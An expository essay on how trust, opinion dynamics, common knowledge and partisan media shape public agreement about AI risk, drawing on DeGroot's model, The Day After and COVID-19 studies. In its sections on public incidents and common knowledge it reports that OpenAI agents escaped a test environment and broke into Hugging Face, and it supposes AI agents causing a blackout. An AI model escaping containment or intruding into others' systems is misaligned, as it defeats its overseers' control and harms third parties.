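Personal ties matter most in a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974. Each person holds an opinion between 0 and 1, and in each round they replace it with a weighted average of the opinions of the people they listen to, usually including their own. The weights represent trust and never change.

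*The DeGroot Learning Model*, an MIT lecture (Wolitzky, 2022), includes an example with three people, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ana is certain that a risk is serious (1), and the other two are certain that it is not (0). Ana gives equal weight to all three opinions. Ben gives half his weight to himself and half to Ana. Cleo gives three-quarters to herself, a quarter to Ben and none to Ana.

After one round Ana is at 1/3, Ben is at 1/2 and Cleo is still at 0. In the next round Cleo moves to 1/8 because she trusts Ben, who has changed his mind. Eventually all three settle at 3/11, or about 27 percent. Ana's worry has influenced Cleo through Ben, even though Cleo has never listened to Ana.

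*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) sets out the conditions for this kind of consensus. People will reach it if a chain of trust, however long, leads from every person to every other, and if opinions do not swing back and forth forever. The second condition holds if at least one person gives some weight to their own current opinion. If two groups listen only to their own members, each can reach its own consensus and stay there.

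This means that a society can agree about AI risk even if its members don't follow the same media. A man who watches only Fox News and a woman who reads only the *New York Times* could reach similar views if they both listened to the same family doctor, or to two doctors who trusted each other. But a single broadcast to the whole country could leave the views of Groups B and C unchanged, or push them further away. In O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, many communities split even though every scientist saw every result.

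A few weak links between groups may bring their opinions together too slowly to help. Suppose two groups of equal size each give 1 percent weight to the other's opinion. The gap between them then shrinks by 2 percent per round and takes about 34 rounds to halve. At 10 percent weight, it halves in about three. Golub and Jackson (2011), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, found that consensus comes more slowly when people listen mostly to others like themselves, and that having more connections does not speed it up. News passed from person to person, by contrast, spreads faster when there are more connections, whether or not they join similar people. Nearly everyone could therefore hear about an AI warning within days while opinions about it took years to converge.

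Consensus can also be wrong. In their 2010 paper, Golub and Jackson assume that everyone starts with an honest but imprecise estimate of the truth. As the society grows, the errors average out only if no individual keeps a substantial share of the influence. If everyone listens to one person, they all adopt that person's mistakes, much as American newspapers adopted the government's account of the Gulf of Tonkin.

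DeGroot's model makes agreement look easier than it is. People in it never lose trust in each other, and they count the same information again whenever it comes back to them through another friend. In one variant that Wolitzky describes, people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. Disagreement can then break the chains of trust needed to resolve it, and society can split into separate clusters.

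### Warnings from people with something to gain

Warnings about AI are unusually hard to trust because many of the most prominent ones come from the companies that build it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that their most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and hoped to influence the rules they would have to follow. Serazio argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI.

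The companies replied that Anthropic had called for regulation for years and that OpenAI had recently paused training its most advanced models. President Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX".

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the fullest answer to these suspicions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Some employees have also risked money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize the company.

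This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear to sell products, but weaker evidence that the fear is justified. The 1,580 researchers have read many of the same arguments, so their opinions are far from independent. Resignations are also easy to overrate. If each of 3,000 employees had a one-in-a-thousand chance of quitting in alarm over a danger that was not real, the chance that at least one would quit is 95 percent. The number of people who quit is therefore better evidence than the fact that someone did.

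Under Bayes' rule, a warning is evidence of danger if the company would be more likely to give it when the danger is real, even if the company gains from giving it. Suppose it would warn 90 percent of the time if the risk were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. Three independent warnings would then raise a listener's estimate of the risk from 20 to about 46 percent, roughly a third of the rise in Group A. A listener who distrusts the company as completely as Group B does would ignore this evidence.

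People who play the danger down often have interests too. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award with him, now warn the public. David Sacks, who suggests in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fears are overblown, is a venture capitalist and an adviser to Trump. With distinguished experts on both sides, listeners can easily trust whichever ones already agree with them, which is the habit that split O'Connor and Weatherall's scientists.

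People usually learn whom to trust by checking past predictions. A weather forecaster who is usually right about rain earns a likelihood ratio well above 1, even from listeners who dislike the television station. Nobody can build such a record for predicting human extinction. A successful precaution would not help either, because a disaster that safety rules prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen. Group B could keep thinking that the warnings mean nothing and never see evidence against that view.

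An independent referee would avoid part of this problem, though it would still need Group C's trust. The idea is popular, with 86 percent of Americans supporting independent safety standards for AI companies in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What people can see for themselves

Some evidence of AI risk doesn't depend on trusting the person who warns about it. A translator who loses work to a chatbot learns firsthand that AI can take jobs, and a school that finds fake nude images of its students learns firsthand about misuse. In terms of Bayes' rule, such experiences may have a high likelihood ratio even for people who give company warnings a ratio of 1, which leaves their beliefs unchanged.

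*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Because this finding is about motivation, it doesn't show that people disbelieved the warning about existential risk.

Public incidents may work in a similar way. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident is harder to dismiss as advertising because the victim was another company and it embarrassed OpenAI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a message combining current problems, the Hugging Face incident and future catastrophes appealed to both men and women, conservative and liberal. The findings come from focus groups whose participants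 registered their reactions as they listened, so they are weak evidence about the country as a whole.

Most people still learn about a hacking incident from someone else, and they can disagree about what it means. One person may see a machine escaping human control, while another sees engineers who were careless about security. Both might want stricter testing, and so agree on policy without agreeing on the facts. Direct experience is also limited to harms that have already happened. A translator may have learned something about AI's effect on jobs this way, but very little about biological weapons, and still has to decide whom to believe about that danger.

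## Why it matters to know that others are worried too

A translator who has lost work to a chatbot may be convinced that AI is dangerous and still do nothing about it. Joining a campaign takes time, and a campaign with few members achieves little. Whether people join therefore depends partly on their second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. Politicians face the same problem and have more to lose, so a country can fail to act on a danger that most of its people privately recognize.

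### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, distinguish this from private knowledge. Suppose the residents of an apartment building each look through a gap in the curtains and see someone vandalizing the courtyard. They all know what happened, but none knows that the neighbors know. Melting Asphalt's *Common Knowledge* similarly describes an oppressive regime where every citizen may know from experience that the government is terrible, but nobody can count on the others knowing it too.

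An old puzzle about two generals shows why the further layers matter. Their divisions will win if they attack together, but the enemy will defeat either one that attacks alone. One general sends a messenger proposing an attack at dawn, but won't attack without a reply, because the messenger may have been caught. The other sends a reply but can't be sure it arrived, so waits for confirmation. No finite number of messages can make both generals certain that they will attack together.

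People coordinate without thinking through endless layers of belief. De Freitas and colleagues propose that when people witness an event openly and together, they take a shortcut and treat it as something everyone knows that everyone knows. In one experiment, participants read short stories, including one about two neighbors and a car crash. When the neighbors had seen the crash in each other's presence, participants were about 88 percent confident that the neighbors knew about it, and still about 73 percent confident of beliefs nested six deep ("she knows that he knows that she knows", and so on). Confidence in the nested beliefs was far lower when one neighbor had only heard in private that the other saw the crash.

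In earlier experiments that the paper describes, people imagined being one of two hunters who could catch a stag together or smaller game alone. They were more willing to try for the stag after a smoke signal that both hunters could see than after a series of private messages. Because these stories involve only two people, they are weaker evidence about how millions of strangers decide what "everybody knows".

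### An audience that knows it is an audience

The political scientist Michael Chwe extended the idea to mass events in *Rational Ritual* (2001). His premise is that people are more likely to support an authority, or a movement against it, the more others support it. *From weddings to football, the value of communal activities*, an article about the book, gives the example of a presidential inauguration. Viewers learn little new from the ceremony, but each can see that everyone else is learning who the president is, and the new president's legitimacy depends on that.

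Chwe also used this account to explain the price of television advertising. In Nyhan's (2005) summary, companies pay extra to advertise on popular programs when they sell things that people want partly because others want them, such as cars, sneakers and beer. Apple introduced the Macintosh during the Super Bowl, the American football final, when tens of millions of people were watching and knew that others were too. The prices fit Chwe's account but don't prove it, because very large audiences are also rare, so advertisers would pay more for them anyway.

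If Chwe is right, fragmentation can do damage that the studies of audience overlap would miss, because those studies do not record whether an outlet's users know about each other. A viewer of the evening news in 1970 could assume that the neighbors had seen the same report. A video about AI-designed viruses might reach just as many people today through recommendation feeds, but each viewer might suppose the feed had picked it for people like themselves.

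### Two parties and one rule

Suppose the leaders of two parties must each announce, on the same day, whether they will back a law requiring safety tests for new AI models. A leader who backs it gains 2 if the other party joins, because the law passes and both share the credit. The same leader loses 3 if the other party stays out and attacks the law as a threat to jobs. Keeping quiet is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the other party will join, backing the law is worth

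2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 60 percent.

Now suppose there is a 70 percent chance that each leader is willing, meaning that they want the law and would back it if they thought the other was likely enough to back it too. Backing the law would then be worth an average of 0.5 to a willing leader, as long as the other acts when willing. But if each believes there is only a 45 percent chance that the other is willing, each expects to lose an average of 0.75 by backing the law, so both keep quiet. Each may then take the other's silence as proof that their guess was right.

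Correcting the mistake in private is not enough. Suppose an adviser secretly shows each leader that the true figure is 70 percent. The first leader now knows that the second is probably willing, but assumes the second still believes the figure is 45 percent and will keep quiet. The second reasons the same way about the first, and the law still has no backers. If the adviser shows the figure to both of them in the same room, it becomes common knowledge, which removes this doubt and makes cooperation a reasonable bet. They may still fail to cooperate, because a leader who expects the other to stay silent, for whatever reason, does best to stay silent too.

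The example also suggests that leaders could manage with less knowledge if they had less to lose. The chance a leader needs is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. If the loss fell from 3 to 1.5, the leaders would need only a 43 percent chance, and their mistaken estimate of 45 percent would be just high enough. A pledge to back the law only if the other party does too would remove the loss altogether.

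### How badly people guess

The best evidence on what people think others believe about a shared danger comes from climate change. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults in April and May 2021 to estimate what percentage of the country was worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four climate policies. They compared the estimates with national polls that Yale University had published the same year, which used the same policy descriptions.

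The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk asked a similar question in their Global Climate Change Survey. They interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Respondents said whether they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming, and how many people in their country they thought would do the same.

| | Actual share | Average guess |
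|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax that pays for other tax cuts | 67% | 37% |
| Support solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support all-renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |
| **125 countries** | | |
| Would give 1% of income | 69% | about 43% |

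Between 79 and 88 percent of Americans guessed too low, depending on the item. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, but supporters of both parties mistook a majority for a minority. People with doctorates were about as wrong as people who had not finished high school. The pattern was much the same outside the United States. In 110 of the 125 countries, most respondents thought fewer than half of their compatriots would contribute, the economists told Carbon Brief (Evans, *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*, 2024).

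Some of this gap probably reflects ignorance rather than pessimism. Many of the American guesses clustered around 50 percent, a natural answer for someone with no idea. If everyone in the global survey had guessed 50, the gap would still have been 19 points instead of 26. The polls may also overstate how much people would do, since saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit them to act, and the economists warned against reading their result as support for any specific policy. But whatever the reason for a low guess, the party leaders in the example would keep quiet at 50 percent as well as at 45.

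A shared news source does not seem to solve the problem. Sparkman and colleagues found that regular users of every kind of news outlet underestimated climate concern and policy support by roughly 25 to 30 points. Viewers of network news did slightly better than non-viewers, and Fox News viewers slightly worse. These small differences may have other causes, since the study only compared people's existing habits. Sparkman and colleagues consider the possibility that impressions of public opinion lag behind real changes in it, especially when no new law has made the change visible. The economists suspect that the media gave too much attention to a small number of climate skeptics.

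No survey seems to have asked the public or legislators the equivalent question about AI risk. Pollsters have asked extensively about people's own views. In early 2026, about two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, with hardly any difference between the parties, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. American local officials told researchers in 2022 and 2023 that they mostly favored government oversight of AI. We don't know whether either group realizes how many others agree. The climate results give some reason to expect that people would underestimate the number, since opinion about AI has also moved faster than the law. Professional politicians may not guess much better. Sparkman and colleagues cite a study in which many congressional staffers underestimated their own districts' support for limits on carbon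 pollution. Adding a question about other people's views to an existing AI poll would cost little.

### The Day After

On November 20, 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear war and its effects on people in and around Kansas City. Estimates of its audience run from 80 million to more than 100 million. Few broadcasts are a better test of whether a common warning produces agreement, because after weeks of controversy everyone knew that everyone else would be watching. More than 100 people gathered at a church in Kansas City, Kansas, to discuss the film afterwards, many visibly shaken, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Citizens, scientists, US officials respond to 'The Day After'* (1983).

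After an advance screening of the film *The Day After*, White House official Kevin Hopkins (1983) warned in a memo of the same name that it could have "a significant effect on public opinion". Forty years later, the film's reputation matches that warning. The headline of Lowry's CNN article, *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, also credits the film with helping to end the Cold War.

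Surveys from the time found no sign that the television film *The Day After* brought Americans together on policy. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. Views on nuclear war and armaments stayed about the same. The researchers also looked at messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement. One change surprised them, a rise in support for President Ronald Reagan, whose nuclear policies the film's makers had hoped to challenge.

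A survey taken on a single evening can miss slower changes. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) found some by questioning the same households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. The film and the controversy around it substantially affected the salience of nuclear war. People came to think they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent one. Even so, more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially those who had seen the film.

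Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched. That fits Chwe's account, since the public argument had made the film an event even for those who missed it. But it also means the study had no unaffected group to compare viewers with. Other news may have contributed too, such as the Soviet Union's walkout from arms talks three days after the broadcast.

The two surveys are compatible if the film affected people's concern but not their policy views. Americans of all political persuasions already thought that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and everyone knew that everyone thought so. They disagreed about whether more weapons or fewer would prevent it. Right after the film, ABC interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who presented the horrors it showed as the reason for the government's existing policy. Two couples understood the film's message in the same way but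 judged it differently. One couple, who supported nuclear deterrence, told a television reporter that it was propaganda. The other, who wanted to freeze the arsenals, called it a slap in the face to the complacent.

Even the sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982, a year before the broadcast, according to *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023). The claim about the Cold War rests largely on Reagan, who wrote in his diary that the film was "very effective" and "left me greatly ...". But Reagan saw it about six weeks before the public did, so his reaction is evidence for the influence of a private screening.

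The case for a broadcast about AI may be somewhat stronger. People knew in 1983 that their neighbors dreaded nuclear war, but they may not know today how many of their neighbors worry about AI. A program that showed them could change their beliefs about what others think, which *The Day After* did not need to do. Viewers would still not learn from it which rule to support.

### Polls, elections, letters and incidents

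Something other than a mass broadcast might also show people that their worry is common. It would work only if people in each group learned about it and knew that people in the other groups had too.

Published polls do badly on this test. Yale had been polling Americans on climate change for more than a decade when Sparkman and colleagues found how badly Americans misjudged each other's views. A poll can be available to everyone but read by few, and those few can't assume that others have read it. Polls may work better in a legislature, where a few hundred members follow the same political news and can cite the figures to one another in a hearing. The two leaders in the example need common knowledge only between themselves.

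Almost everyone hears the result of a national election and knows that supporters of the other side have heard it too. But a vote covers many issues at once, so after the American midterm elections of November 2026, each party could explain its wins and losses without mentioning AI. A referendum on a single AI rule would show much more clearly what voters think of that rule, though only to people in the state or country that held it.

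An open letter makes its signers known to one another. The letter calling for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 had over 33,700 signatures, according to Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Many prominent people signed a shorter statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. After that, a worried AI researcher no longer had reason to feel alone among colleagues. It is much less clear that a Republican voter in Ohio knew about either text, or would expect a Democratic neighbor to know. A letter from politicians of both parties would address the two leaders' problem more directly, particularly if the organizers kept the names secret until enough people on each side had signed, so that nobody risked standing alone.

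Incidents vary the most in how clearly they show people that others have noticed. If AI agents caused a blackout across half a country, people would see their neighbors' windows go dark and know at once that everyone had noticed. Most harm from AI so far has been much less visible. Translators who lose work one at a time each have good evidence of harm, but they can't see what is happening to the others. The break-in at Hugging Face was public, but someone who read about it had little reason to assume that the neighbors had read about it too.

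## What the pandemic showed about trust and partisan news

COVID-19 was a danger that almost no one could miss. By the middle of March 2020 it filled about 70 percent of airtime on American cable and broadcast news, and empty streets showed people that their neighbors had heard about it too. Americans still disagreed about how dangerous the virus was and what to do about it. The pandemic is the best-measured recent case of divided audiences facing a shared danger, because phones recorded where people went, ratings companies recorded what they watched, and governments recorded who died.

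### Early agreement

In February 2020, the United States had a near-consensus about the coronavirus, and it was too optimistic. For much of the month, news outlets and politicians on both sides suggested that the virus would probably be contained, according to *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022). Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's institute for infectious diseases, suggested the same.

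Tucker Carlson, a conservative host on Fox News, was an exception. On January 28, more than a month before the first American death, he spent a large part of his program on the virus. He kept returning to it through February and blamed China for hiding the danger. Sean Hannity, whose program came on right after Carlson's, barely mentioned the virus until the end of February. He then played it down and accused Democrats of using it against President Trump. On March 10, Hannity told viewers that about 30 Americans had died, most of them from one nursing home, and that 26 people had been shot in Chicago in one weekend.

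### One channel, two accounts

Until then the two programs had been much alike. Bursztyn and colleagues used software to compare transcripts from 2019 and found that no other program on Fox News or MSNBC was much closer to Hannity's than Carlson's was, either in its topics or in how it covered them. The audiences were similar too, and many people watched both. Most studies of fragmentation count audiences by outlet, so they would put all of these viewers in one group.

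On April 3, 2020, the team surveyed 1,045 Republican Fox News viewers aged 55 or older and asked when they had first changed their behavior because of the virus. In February, the changes were mostly washing their hands more and avoiding crowds. Hannity's viewers had changed four to five days later than viewers of other Fox programs, and Carlson's three to four days earlier. This doesn't show that the programs caused the difference, because people who did not want to worry may have preferred Hannity, and respondents may have misremembered the dates.

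The researchers therefore looked for differences in viewing that were unrelated to opinions about the virus. In some places, more people happen to have a television on during Hannity's hour, and where Fox News is also popular, more of them watch Hannity. The researchers used this combination to predict how much each area watched him. To keep Hannity's own appeal out of the prediction, they counted only televisions tuned to other channels during his hour and measured Fox's popularity by its ratings at other hours. Economists call this an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause.

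Areas that leaned one standard deviation more toward Hannity over Carlson, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, had about 26 percent more COVID-19 deaths by March 28 and 38 percent more by April 4. In a simpler comparison that adjusted for county characteristics, the March 28 difference was only 4 percent. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size. Most counties also had few deaths that early, so a large percentage increase could mean a handful of deaths.

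The timing supports a causal reading. The programs differed most in mid-February, their viewers' behavior differed most around the start of March, and the effect on cases peaked in mid-March, with the effect on deaths following about two weeks later. The gap in coverage had closed by mid-March, after Trump declared a national emergency and Hannity began treating the virus as a crisis. But the method compares only these two programs, so it can't show how viewers would have fared watching neither.

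An experiment in December 2020 helps explain why commentators had so much influence. Bursztyn and colleagues offered 1,000 regular viewers of Fox News or MSNBC a gift card for correctly guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases. Before guessing, each could watch one clip from either a straight news program or an opinion program. About 75 percent of the Fox viewers and 60 percent of the MSNBC viewers chose the opinion program, and raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference. Most believed the opinion program was at least as likely as the straight news program to contain the answer.

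Hannity's viewers trusted him about COVID-19, and he was wrong. Their case doesn't fit the common description of the American response as a failure of trust. Carlson's viewers were better off in February for believing a commentator over the reassuring officials.

### Distancing and masks

The two programs differed for only weeks, but the partisan divide persisted. Hunt Allcott and colleagues found in 2020 that areas with more Republicans did less social distancing, and that Republicans and Democrats described their own behavior and the risk differently. *The health costs of losing political representation*, which summarizes this research, also describes a study of 15 million smartphones that linked weaker distancing in Republican counties to more infections and deaths later.

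An early partisan gap in caution could partly reflect local danger rather than politics. According to *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*, the virus first hit Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections. Between October 2020 and February 2021, however, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had up to three times the death rate of Democratic-leaning ones. If local danger had been the main reason for the gap, the gap should have shrunk by then.

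Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023) combined smartphone locations with 13,334 survey responses collected from April 2020 to February 2021 in *A tale of two pandemics*. They found that the partisan gap in caution persisted throughout, even among people at heightened risk of dying. Other studies found that party was the best predictor of who wore a mask, and that it predicted support for restrictions better than losing a job or wages did. These correlations show how closely caution followed party, but party also correlates with where people live, what they do for a living and whom they know.

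Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2022), in *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News*, came closer to identifying a cause. They used the fact that Fox News's channel number varies from place to place. People flipping through channels tend to spend more time on low-numbered ones, so a low number brings Fox extra viewers who did not seek it out. They combined local viewing figures with the movements of about 8 million phones. A 10 percent increase in Fox viewing in a zip code reduced the share of people staying at home by 0.76 percentage points. The results for CNN and MSNBC, which supported lockdowns, were inconclusive.

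This design can show cause and effect as long as channel numbers have no other connection to staying at home. The team checked that channel numbers were unrelated to the local characteristics that predict distancing. The result applies mainly to casual viewers, since devoted ones will find the channel whatever its number. It also does not show whether viewers were responding to what Fox broadcast that spring or had learned over many years to doubt experts.

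The hosts seem to have had some influence of their own. In the 2020 working paper, Simonov and colleagues found the largest effects in late March and April, when the White House was recommending distancing but several Fox hosts were still attacking it. If viewers had simply been following the president, the effect should have weakened.

### Vaccines

The partisan gap in deaths became clear only after vaccines arrived, at least in Florida and Ohio. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) linked 538,159 deaths in those states between 2018 and 2021 to 2017 voter records. They used the years before the pandemic to predict how many people in each party, age group and county would normally have died, then counted the deaths above that number.

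| | Republican excess deaths | Democratic excess deaths | Gap after adjusting for age and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |

The change came when all adults in both states became eligible for a vaccine, and the later gap was widest in counties with low vaccination rates. Both facts point to vaccination as the reason. But Wallace and colleagues had no record of who was vaccinated, and they say that party may stand in for other risks, such as poor health or a lack of insurance. The pattern also varied by state and age. Most of the gap was in Ohio, and in Florida it was not statistically significant over the pandemic as a whole. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. The published estimates are also lower than those in the team's 2022 working paper, which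 put the Republican excess death rate after vaccines at 153 percent above the Democratic one, compared with 43 percent in the published version.

Poor health is an important alternative explanation. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) followed Americans born mostly between 1977 and 1982. Conservatives and liberals in this group were about equally healthy in 2008, but by 2016 to 2018 the most conservative were the least healthy. Between 2020 and 2022, those who called themselves very conservative were 1.1 percentage points more likely to die of disease than those who called themselves very liberal. Excluding COVID-19 deaths left a gap of about 0.8 points, though this estimate is imprecise because few people of that age die. Wallace and colleagues compared each party's death rate with its own rate before the pandemic, which accounts for a constant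 difference in health but not one that was still growing.

Fox News probably slowed vaccination for a time. *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Pinna, Picard and Goessmann, 2022) used channel numbers in the same way as Simonov and colleagues. In May and June 2021, an extra hour of Fox per week in the average household reduced weekly completed vaccinations by 0.35 to 0.76 per 100 residents. The effect appeared only among people under 65 and faded at the end of June. Pinna and colleagues found no effect of Fox on earlier flu vaccination and concluded that Fox had led viewers to doubt the COVID-19 vaccine rather than vaccines in general. But their flu data covered people on Medicare, most of whom are over 65, so the data provide little evidence about the younger adults who were affected in 2021.

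Other evidence suggests that the lasting effect was small. *Media use and vaccine resistance* analyzes a June 2021 poll in which the vaccination rate among Fox News users was not significantly below the national average of 66 percent. *A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates* compared counties using a wider range of variables and found no consistent connection between vaccination and cable viewing. However, its model adjusts for how counties voted in 2020, which would hide part of Fox's effect if Fox influenced votes as well as vaccinations. The results are also compatible with Fox mainly leading people to delay vaccination.

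Carlson, who had warned about the virus before almost anyone else on television, went on to present deaths that followed vaccination as deaths caused by the vaccine, contrary to the evidence. A viewer who had concluded from his warnings in February 2020 that he was a better guide than the health authorities would have been misled about the vaccine a year later.

### Trust in other countries

Comparisons between countries give trust a larger role than American studies can. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) examined 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted infection rates for conditions that governments cannot easily change, such as altitude, season, wealth and population density, then tested what else was associated with low rates. Official scores of pandemic preparedness did not predict these rates. Countries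 where people trusted the government had fewer infections, and the association was stronger for trust in other people. In richer countries, both kinds of trust were also associated with higher vaccination rates.

Denmark ranks at about the 75th percentile for both trust in government and trust in other people. If every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and if trust causes lower infection rates, the world would have had about 13 percent fewer infections. The same calculation for trust in other people gives 40 percent, with a range of 24 to 51. The larger figure makes sense because reducing infections depends on people acting together. Staying at home achieves more when others do it too, so someone who expects strangers to ignore the rules has less reason to follow them.

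It is far from certain that trust itself reduced infections. Bollyky and colleagues tested each factor separately, and they report that low trust in other people is closely tied to income inequality and government corruption. Inequality could both lower trust and spread disease, for example by crowding poor families into small apartments and leaving them unable to miss work. In that case, raising trust without reducing inequality might prevent few infections. Some of the trust surveys were also conducted during the pandemic, so a country's success in handling the virus may have raised trust rather than resulted from it.

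*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids the second problem by using American surveys from 2002 to 2018. Higher trust before the pandemic was still associated with fewer deaths during it, but inequality may again be part of the explanation. Incomplete records are a further difficulty. According to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, countries with more trust also had more complete COVID-19 data, perhaps because people who trust health workers are more willing to get tested. Missing infections in low-trust countries would tend to hide the benefits of trust, but Bollyky and colleagues had to estimate those infections with a model, and errors in the estimates could understate or overstate the benefits.

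This evidence is decent support for the idea that trust helped, but only a poor guide to how much. It is even weaker evidence that shared media helped. Denmark has a widely used public broadcaster, high trust and relatively little corruption, and we can't tell which of these mattered by comparing countries. Iceland and Singapore also did well at preventing infections and deaths, though their media and governments have little in common.

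Brazil shows that trust in a leader can do harm. According to *The Social Lives of Infectious Diseases*, official messages encouraged Brazilians to carry on as normal, and President Jair Bolsonaro spread misleading information about treatments. Supporters, including some doctors, turned to hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug with no proven effect on COVID-19. Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality*, found that municipalities where Bolsonaro got more votes had higher peaks of excess deaths. Their data describe municipalities rather than individuals and do not identify a cause. But the pattern resembles the American one even though Brazil has a different media system, which suggests that a party's message can reach its supporters without a partisan cable channel.

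### When distrust is reasonable

For *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024) surveyed 443,455 American adults in 24 rounds. The share who trusted physicians and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024, with declines in every age, gender, race, education and income group.

The drop looks steeper than it was because it starts from a high point in April 2020. In Gallup polls that Perlis and colleagues cite, the share of Americans who rated doctors' ethics highly rose from 65 percent in 2019 to 77 percent in 2020, then fell to 56 percent by 2023. That was 21 points below the peak but only 9 below 2019. In August 2022, Perlis and colleagues also stopped asking about trust in handling the outbreak and began asking about trust in general. People who answered both versions gave similar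 answers, and trust was falling before and after the change.

This distrust existed in both parties. In the 2023 rounds, about 51 percent of Democrats trusted physicians and hospitals a lot, compared with 39 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of independents and others. Only 35 percent of all respondents trusted scientists a lot, though another 49 percent trusted them somewhat. Elder and O'Brian surveyed 21,751 Americans in 2024 and found that Republicans' trust in their own doctors was only about 3 points lower than Democrats' on a scale from 0 to 100. Republicans with chronic illnesses were also slightly more doubtful that their medicines worked.

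Perhaps people were right to lose some trust. Officials had been too reassuring in February 2020. American health authorities advised the public against wearing masks before recommending them that April, and their advice on other matters changed quickly too. A source that makes confident mistakes deserves less trust the next time, so it was reasonable to stop taking official reassurance at face value.

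But this explains only part of what happened. The mistake of February 2020 was to underestimate the virus, so a person who learned from it should have become more cautious, not less. Distrust also spread to doctors and hospitals, who had not set the policy. When Perlis and colleagues asked the people who trusted medicine least why they felt that way, 35 percent said that doctors and hospitals put money before patients, the most common answer, and about 28 percent complained of poor care. Those 200 people may have distrusted medicine long before 2020, so their answers don't show why trust fell among everyone else.

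A pandemic does not always damage trust in doctors, and in China that trust appears to have risen. In *Investigating the Relationships Between Public Health Literacy and Public Trust in Physicians*, 74 percent of respondents trusted physicians during the pandemic, compared with 64 percent in an earlier study. The comparison is loose, because the later survey asked only about doctors' ability to treat COVID-19. Perlis and colleagues note that Chinese public messages had presented doctors as leading the fight against the virus.

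People who lose trust in medicine may also take fewer precautions. Perlis and colleagues found that unvaccinated Americans who trusted physicians and hospitals a lot had roughly two to four times the odds of being vaccinated by the next round of the survey as those with no trust. They do not claim that trust caused the difference. If it did, officials who overstate their confidence in one emergency could make the next one harder to handle, even if their advice is right that time.

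### From a virus to AI

AI risk resembles the pandemic in some of the ways that mattered most. Most people can't work out for themselves how deadly a new virus is, or whether an AI model could help someone design one, so they depend on experts. Experts can also agree and be wrong, as they were in February 2020. If everyone in a country had trusted the same officials that month, they would have agreed on a response that was too weak.

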